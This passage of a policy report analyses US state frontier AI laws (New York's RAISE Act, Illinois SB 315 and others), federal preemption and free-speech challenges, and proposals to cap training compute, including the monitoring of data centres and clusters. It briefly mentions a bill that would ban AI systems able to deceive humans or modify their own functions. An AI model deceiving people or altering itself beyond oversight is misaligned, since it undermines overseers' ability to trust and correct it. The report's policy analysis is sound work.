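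Hochul's release on signing the Act, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, describes this alignment as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. In the same release, Bores says the law goes beyond SB 53 in significant ways. Both descriptions are fair, because the main duties are the same but New York added a regulator, a registration duty and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York did not copy SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers.

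Under the RAISE Act, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The developer can amend the report later, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation before filing.

The shorter deadline applies to fewer events than it would have under the June version. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the June version covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that version, Quillback might have had to report a theft of its parameters within three days. The final Act has the same narrow rule on stolen parameters as SB 53. Quillback would therefore have to report any resulting deaths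 or injuries to New York sooner than to California, but it might not have to report the theft itself to either state.

### Section 1428: a filing before development

Section 1428, which has no counterpart in SB 53, prohibits large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and pay their share of the regulator's costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

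The required statement must give the company's names and addresses, identify its owners, and list three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

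In practice, a company has to file before it starts training its first frontier model in New York. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. If Quillback has never trained such a model, it isn't a frontier developer while it plans its first run. It becomes one on the day the run starts, and from then on it needs a current filing to continue developing the model in New York.

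The timing also depends on where Quillback develops the model. If it trains the model entirely in Texas and then sells access to customers in Manhattan, it must file before it deploys the model in New York, but not before training. If some of the engineers responsible for the training run work in Brooklyn, Quillback is probably developing the model partly in New York, so the duty to file begins with the run.

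Section 1428 creates no licensing power, since it doesn't authorise officials to approve, reject or revoke a statement and sets no standard for judging one. The developer meets the first condition by having the statement on file. Under A3356, by contrast, a company must first obtain a licence, and the bill sets out when the secretary may refuse, suspend or revoke it.

Some of the wording still lets the regulator make filing harder. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials could ask for more than names and owners, such as each company's training compute, and could probably treat an incomplete statement as not filed. The RAISE Act also authorises rules to implement its provisions and allows additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. But requiring more information is different from judging the model. If Quillback supplied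 everything on the form and paid its share, it would be hard to base on this text a rule that let officials reject the filing because they thought the model too dangerous.

The Department of Financial Services (DFS) divides the cost of administering the Act among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't say whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue or some other measure. A company can't pay until the department has calculated its share, so a delay could leave it unsure whether it had met the payment condition. The most natural reading is that no payment is "required" until the department has asked for it.

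Section 1428 sets no limit on compute either. Quillback could file the same statement for a run ten times as large. The section therefore creates a duty to register and pay a fee, though its opening sentence is worded as a prohibition.

Registration does fix one weakness of SB 53, under which officials may not know which companies the law covers. New York's regulator must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. If a well-known AI company is missing, journalists and competitors can ask why. The list will leave out frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which don't have to register. A filing alone also won't show how far a company's models exceed the threshold, because the statement the law requires doesn't include training compute.

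### Penalties for not filing or not complying

If a company fails to file or submits false information, the regulator can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and can also recover any fees the company owes. Quillback could afford the fine if it wanted to avoid registering. A full year without a filing would cost it $365,000 in penalties, compared with about $140 million to rent the chips for its training run at Heim and Koessler's price.

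The attorney general can separately sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The New York State Assembly text lists the grounds: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow the company's own framework. A missing disclosure statement might also count as a document that the company failed to transmit, in which case the attorney general could seek a penalty in addition to the $1,000 a day.

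The Act doesn't expressly let anyone halt a training run or withdraw a model because a company hasn't filed. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could perhaps ask a court to order a persistent offender to file. The company could end the dispute by filing. Private individuals can't sue under the Act.

### The portal and the new regulator

The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of DFS. In September 2026 Hochul named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act.

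Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register. DFS has told large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a spokesperson confirmed that the state could act against companies that don't register, but declined to explain how.

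Registered companies must also send DIGIT confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS wants these within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, though a company can agree on another reasonable schedule with DIGIT. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

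Hochul's December release had promised an office that would "assess large frontier developers", but in section 1428 "assess" means to charge developers a share of the costs. The Act doesn't instruct DIGIT to test models itself. The state has since created a separate body to test them, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't examine unreleased models. A development licence could have made access to unreleased models a condition of training.

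Governor Hochul has suggested that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The RAISE Act doesn't require one. From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must report each year on incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act. It could recommend a different compute threshold, but the legislature would have to make the change because 10^26 is part of the statutory definition of a frontier model.

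## Other states, and the federal attempts to override state rules

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law with a threshold of 10^26 operations when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah have also introduced frontier AI bills. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want a single national standard, but Congress has not passed a law overriding state rules.

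### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 covers much the same companies as California's and New York's laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the three together, with a shared threshold of 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also uses California's figures for catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical incidents and register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

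Illinois differs from other states in that it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Quillback, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, would face audits from 1 January 2028 if it qualified by the previous autumn. A smaller rival whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2029 would qualify at the start of 2030, and its audits would begin that April.

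The audit checks whether a company complies, not whether its model is safe enough to release. A company that promises little in its framework should pass easily. But an auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, while officials in California might learn of the skipped test only from a whistleblower. Since the three states ask for nearly the same framework, an audit in Illinois could also turn up evidence that a company broke the other two states' laws.

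The penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so supporters describe the three laws as a national standard created by states.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah

Michigan's HB 4668 sets its thresholds in dollars, not computing operations. To be covered, a company must have developed a foundation model with computing power worth at least $5 million, according to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025). It must also spend more than $100 million a year on developing such models, according to The Gander, a local news site.

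These conditions can cover different companies than a threshold of 10^26 operations would. At Heim and Koessler's estimated price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. A company that trained 25 models of that size in a year would spend $125 million and fall under the Michigan bill, although none of its models would reach even the EU's threshold. The bill would not cover a company that spent $84 million on a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and had no other model spending that year.

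Companies covered by HB 4668 would have to test for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards against "critical risk", which the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* defines as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A committee reported the bill on 11 September 2025, and the House referred it again a week later. LegiPlex, a bill tracker, listed no further action as of June 2026. The legislative session ends with the year, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027 if it hasn't passed.

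Massachusetts legislators have borrowed from both of California's bills. *Senate Docket, No. 1909* (2025) repeats the vetoed SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million, and its lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. *Senate No. 2630* follows SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, no cost condition, and a higher tier for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

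By July 2026, Massachusetts senators were considering frontier AI rules as part of a larger economic development bill. The Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment dated 23 July, would add a requirement that large developers publish an overall assessment of catastrophic risks.

A House proposal, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, has the same compute threshold but counts only "AI-derived" revenue toward the $500 million. A retailer that trained a frontier model and had $50 billion in sales, with $100 million in AI revenue, would be a large frontier developer under the Senate text but not under the House amendment. Applying the narrower test would also mean deciding how much of a company's revenue comes from AI, which is hard when the company sells AI features as part of other products.

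Utah's HB 286 combined 10^26 operations with the $500 million tier. It would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan if they offered a chatbot that minors could foreseeably use and that had more than one million monthly users. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

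### Federal preemption and the December 2025 order

The White House could lobby Utah's legislators, but a court needs a legal ground to strike down a law that a state has passed. Suppose Quillback, an AI developer, has its headquarters in California, trains its model in a Texas data centre and sells access to it in New York. It could challenge California's and New York's rules on three constitutional grounds: federal preemption, interstate commerce and free speech.

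The preemption argument has three premises: that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law superior to state law, that federal law governs the training of frontier models, and that state rules intrude on that federal law. State rules could intrude because Congress expressly excluded them, because it left no room for them, or because they conflict with what it required or intended. If all three premises hold, New York can't enforce its rules against Quillback.

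Congress has passed no statute on training frontier models, so state rules have nothing to conflict with. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, so the moratorium has no legal effect on the states (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify such laws for the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

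An executive order can't by itself preempt state law. The Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, treaties and laws made under the Constitution above state law, and only Congress can enact federal statutes. A president can give orders to federal officials, but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to change anyone else's legal duties. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it held that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills by executive order. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote of Trump's order that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

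A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only under authority Congress has given it. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. Even if the commission has it, the preemption argument is weak against laws that use compute thresholds. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it is hardly obstructed by a New York rule that makes Quillback publish its safety framework and punishes misleading statements about it.

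The order's task force can only bring or join lawsuits, and a judge then decides whether the state law is invalid. In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't classify anyone by race or sex, so that argument would not help Quillback.

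The case also set no precedent, because Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement for the law on 14 May, before the court issued any ruling. Colorado had already agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the open matters and staff of an AI task force announced in January, apparently the one Trump had ordered (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). The new task force has a wider remit, including crime and foreign misuse of AI, but it also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits about AI (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The department doesn't appear to have sued any state over a compute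 threshold.

### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Quillback would start from this rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It would point out that training a model in Texas and selling it nationwide is interstate commerce. It would then argue that New York's rules in practice govern the Texas training run, because no company can afford a separate frontier model for each state, and that the burden clearly exceeds any benefit to New Yorkers.

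New York would reply that it treats companies from every state alike and that a state law isn't invalid merely because it changes how people do business in other states. The Supreme Court accepted the second argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork sold there. The justices disagreed, however, about how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

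Quillback could answer that pork producers can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, whereas repeating a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million in rented chips. This would be a serious argument against a New York rule on how to train the model, such as a ban on certain training data, especially if Texas or California required the opposite. It is much weaker against the RAISE Act, because Quillback can publish a framework and file a disclosure statement without training a second model.

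Each state's connection to the company also matters. California is regulating a company headquartered there, and New York is regulating a company that sells its model there. New York's registration duty doesn't apply to a training run wholly in Texas until Quillback brings the model to New York. A New York law that banned training above 10^26 operations in Texas, even for models that never reached New York, would be far harder to defend. It would directly control conduct entirely outside the state rather than set terms for New York's own market.

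Industry groups stress the combined cost of many state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption. At a debate on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of state AI laws in general, but laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations exempt nearly all small businesses, and the ones in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a company complying with one already meets most of the requirements of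 the others.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Quillback could argue that a published safety framework is speech and that the state dictates its subject, so courts should require a very strong justification. It could add that a speculative risk of catastrophe doesn't provide one. This argument doesn't depend on where the chips are, because the First Amendment binds every state.

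The states would reply that courts review some commercial disclosures more leniently. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states can require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, provided the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. A model's release date and intended uses fit the description "factual and uncontroversial" well, but an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon fits less well because experts may disagree about it.

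The closest current case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but has no compute threshold. xAI has sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

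xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. On 22 July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief defended transparency laws there, and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil-society groups also backed the state in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

A win for California on AB 2013 wouldn't settle a challenge to SB 53, because a summary of datasets is more factual than a judgement about catastrophic risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought those reports compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. Quillback could make the same argument about its risk framework. California could answer that SB 53 lets each company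 set its own standards and describe them in its own words. The trade-secret claim would also be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

xAI made a broader claim in its Colorado suit, arguing that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression (LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026)). If courts accepted this, Quillback could describe New York's duty to file before developing a model as a restraint on speech before it happens. New York could reply that the duty depends on the number of operations, whatever the model expresses, and that officials can't refuse a complete filing. A licensing law would be more vulnerable, since an official could prevent the expression altogether.

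### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Congress could pass the federal statute that the preemption argument lacks. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on the use or deployment of AI would apparently survive. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft would not let any federal agency block a model's release.

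The draft would replace the suspended rules with similar federal duties for models above 10^26 operations, including safety frameworks, incident reports and private audits. Federal penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation might cost Quillback $30 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

For Quillback, the draft would probably suspend the state duties to write a framework for managing the risks of development. New York could still regulate how a hospital used the finished model. It is less clear whether the draft would suspend the transparency report that a developer must publish on release, since the report describes a product of development but deployment triggers it. Courts would have to decide many such cases, perhaps after much of the three years had passed. Fiefia has said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers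 from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned in a letter that technology companies would use the provision in court against state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size. Under the bill, states could not create "new substantive obligations" for developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or disclose risks, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" by itself doesn't settle whether those existing laws would stay in force. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' decisions about what they buy.

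On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but preserve those more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A new version would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

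A federal floor would require courts to decide which of two laws is more protective. Suppose the federal law required Quillback to report any theft of its model's parameters within seven days. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but covers a theft only if it leads to injury, death or a catastrophe. New York's rule would survive if courts compared only the deadlines, but it might not if they compared which incidents each law covers.

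The governors' position leaves room for a federal law on frontier models. On 22 November, the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, and to leave national and international risks to the federal government (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Fiefia would similarly assign catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Under that division, compute thresholds would belong mostly in federal law, because the state laws that use them mainly address catastrophic risk. Fiefia still wants Utah to pass his bill because Congress has not yet acted.

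## Proposals to cap training compute

No compute threshold enacted in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois forbids a training run because of its size. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would halt work on AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had written rules for them. Researchers have also proposed ceilings between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, mainly as terms of an international agreement.

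### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and place a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. It defines superintelligence, without mentioning compute, as a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' summary defines "advanced" AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

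This is almost exactly the EU's threshold. Under EU law, Quillback, the hypothetical company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, must notify the European Commission and can then start training. Under the bill, it would have to wait, and it couldn't shorten the wait by showing that its model was safe. The wait has no fixed end, and a president who disliked the law could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty.

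After the pause, a licensing system would replace the cap. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

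Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they violated the law recklessly. This penalty makes small errors in counting compute matter much more than in Europe, where the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The word "recklessly" would probably protect someone who had estimated carefully, but a prudent company would still plan its training runs well below the limit.

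Sanders and Casar narrowed the permanent ban before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could have argued that this wording included some existing chatbots. The later definition, which Common Dreams quotes in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

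The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The ban could cover models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, since a fairly small model can deceive someone. The number of models covered would depend on how much deception or help with a weapon was enough to count.

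Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the proposal little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for the pause and the ban. But the bills lapse in early January 2027, and President Trump would probably veto a successor bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

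### Bills that restrict data centres or deployment

Sanders had already proposed a different kind of limit in March 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), U.S. Senate bill S. 4214. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It would restrict the supply of computation and sets no threshold in operations.

Under the bill, a site with a single owner or operator would count as an AI data centre if it met either of two tests. The first is that companies use the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second is that the site has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and is equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid. A site could meet the second test without running any AI; for example, a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer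 used only for weather forecasting would qualify.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site at the bill's 20-megawatt limit could therefore hold about 20,000 chips, enough to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about five months. Quillback could also do its whole run in an existing, larger data centre. The moratorium would slow the growth of training runs over the years but wouldn't forbid any particular run.

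The moratorium would end only when Congress passed one or more laws that expressly terminated it and met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before their release, and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving subsidies, and give local communities the power to reject the centres. A company that proved its models safe might therefore still be unable to build if Congress had not legislated on the economic gains.

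The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would restrict deployment rather than cap training compute. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. A developer could still train a model of any size without breaking the ban on deployment, as long as it kept the model in-house.

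### Ceilings in proposed international agreements

The most detailed plans for a permanent or open-ended cap are proposed agreements between countries. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight sets of measures for enforcing such agreements. Four come from 2025 proposals by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues. Under such an agreement, each government would have to write the limits into its own law and let others check that it was enforcing them.

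Scher et al. would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require oversight of runs at or above 10^22. Miotti et al. and Aguirre would set the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27, and require licences from 10^25.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is less definite about a number. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold, and mentions 10^25 operations as an "initial ceiling" often cited in regulatory proposals. But it describes crossing that figure as a trigger for closer scrutiny rather than a ban, so it is safer to treat 10^25 as an example than as a recommendation.

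The table shows how the three ceilings would have applied to models and training runs discussed earlier in this report if each ceiling had been in force when training began.

| Model or run | Training operations | Ceiling of 10^24, oversight from 10^22 | Ceiling of 10^25 | Ceiling of 10^27, licence from 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's example with 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 | Allowed with oversight | Allowed | Allowed |
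| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10^23 | Allowed with oversight | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Licence needed |
| Quillback's run | 2 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Licence needed |
| GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Above 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Licence needed, if below 10^27 |

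The two lower ceilings would also have forbidden the roughly fifteen models that Epoch AI placed between 10^25 and 10^26 operations in May 2026. A ceiling of 10^27 would probably have forbidden none of the models in the table and would mostly constrain future training runs. If Quillback's runs grew fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave for the largest runs in 2024, they would reach 10^27 in about 14 months.

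A ceiling of 10^24 operations is far below the training compute of models that millions of people already use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime, based on the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed, that would let people keep using existing systems because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. The low ceiling makes sense as a safety margin. Developers learn to do more with the same compute, so a run of 10^24 operations in a few years could produce a much better model than one today.

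### Limits on post-training and cluster speed

A cap on new training runs does not settle what companies may do with large models they already have. Suppose the cap is 10^24 operations and a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 before the law took effect. If only new operations count, the company can add 9 × 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning, which may make the model much more capable, although nobody could lawfully train such a model from scratch. If the old operations count as well, the company cannot train the model any further, even briefly to correct a dangerous fault.

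Some designs therefore add a stricter limit on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. With a post-training limit of 10^23 operations, Quillback could train a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 billion more tokens. That is plenty for correcting faults and adapting the model to legal work, but a tenth of what the general ceiling would allow. The limit would have to apply to the total of all post-training on a model, or Quillback could start a new round each time it reached 10^23 operations.

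One reason to limit cluster speed is that inspectors can't watch every computer. In Barnett's regime, states would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Smaller clusters would stay outside these data centres, so the agreement has to set a maximum size for them.

Take a cluster of 16 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate:

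- 10^22 operations take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days;
- 10^24 operations take a hundred times as long, or about five years.

If states exempted clusters of this size, an owner could enter the oversight band undetected in less than three weeks. Breaking the ceiling, however, would take five years of continuous training, by which time the chips would be old and the project probably pointless. With 1,600 chips, the same run would take 18 days. The exempt cluster size and the ceiling on total training compute therefore have to be set together, and an agreement that lowered one would eventually have to lower the other.

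Speed limits can also apply to large, monitored clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 operations per second as a figure for cluster capacity in regulatory proposals. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with that peak speed would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 operations, so inspectors would have months to notice a training run approaching that ceiling. If the ceiling were 10^25, the cluster would reach it in about three days, leaving inspectors almost no time.

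Unlike a limit on training compute, a speed limit also restricts how fast a cluster can run a finished model. This matters if a model becomes more capable when it has more computation to work through a problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose enforcing some limits in hardware, for instance with chips that stop after a set number of operations. They concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to chips, are not ready to deploy.

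### The case for a ceiling

The main argument for a cap is that preventing a training run means watching far fewer places than controlling a trained model would, since the model could run on many small clusters. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few. It is also easy to copy, as the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a company trained a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and then deleted the model, other governments might never be able to confirm that every copy was gone.

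This argument supports a licence to train as well as a cap. Anyone who prefers a cap must also doubt that officials could tell safe training runs from dangerous ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues give one reason for doubt, arguing that tests for dangerous capabilities can't reveal unknown ways of failing. A licensing regulator would be judging a model that didn't exist yet, using tests that might miss the worst problems, while the applicant had billions of dollars at stake. Under a cap, officials wouldn't have to make that judgement or face pressure over it.

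How much this matters depends largely on how dangerous one expects the next models to be. Some of the bill's supporters work at AI companies and expect a catastrophe. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, told the sponsors that the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who agrees with him will accept large losses to prevent the next training run. Someone who expects the next model to be a better programming assistant with some new security problems will think disclosure, testing and perhaps licences are enough.

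A government that thinks a cap would be a mistake today could still have reason to prepare for one. Barnett points out that governments might later decide to stop AI development but be unable to, because chips had spread too widely or a dangerous model was already in circulation. He recommends preserving the option now, at relatively small cost. The monitoring this requires would also be useful for slower or narrower restrictions, such as requiring certain safety techniques during training.

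### Lost benefits

A cap on training compute forbids useful models along with dangerous ones. A cap of 10^25 operations would block a general model trained with 5 × 10^25, which might have helped chemists find medicines or found software flaws before criminals did.

Supporters reply that most AI would continue. Casar said that his bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about potential medical breakthroughs. Barnett would keep existing models in use and permit some new training runs, such as those with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains. A laboratory could still train a specialised model of proteins, for example.

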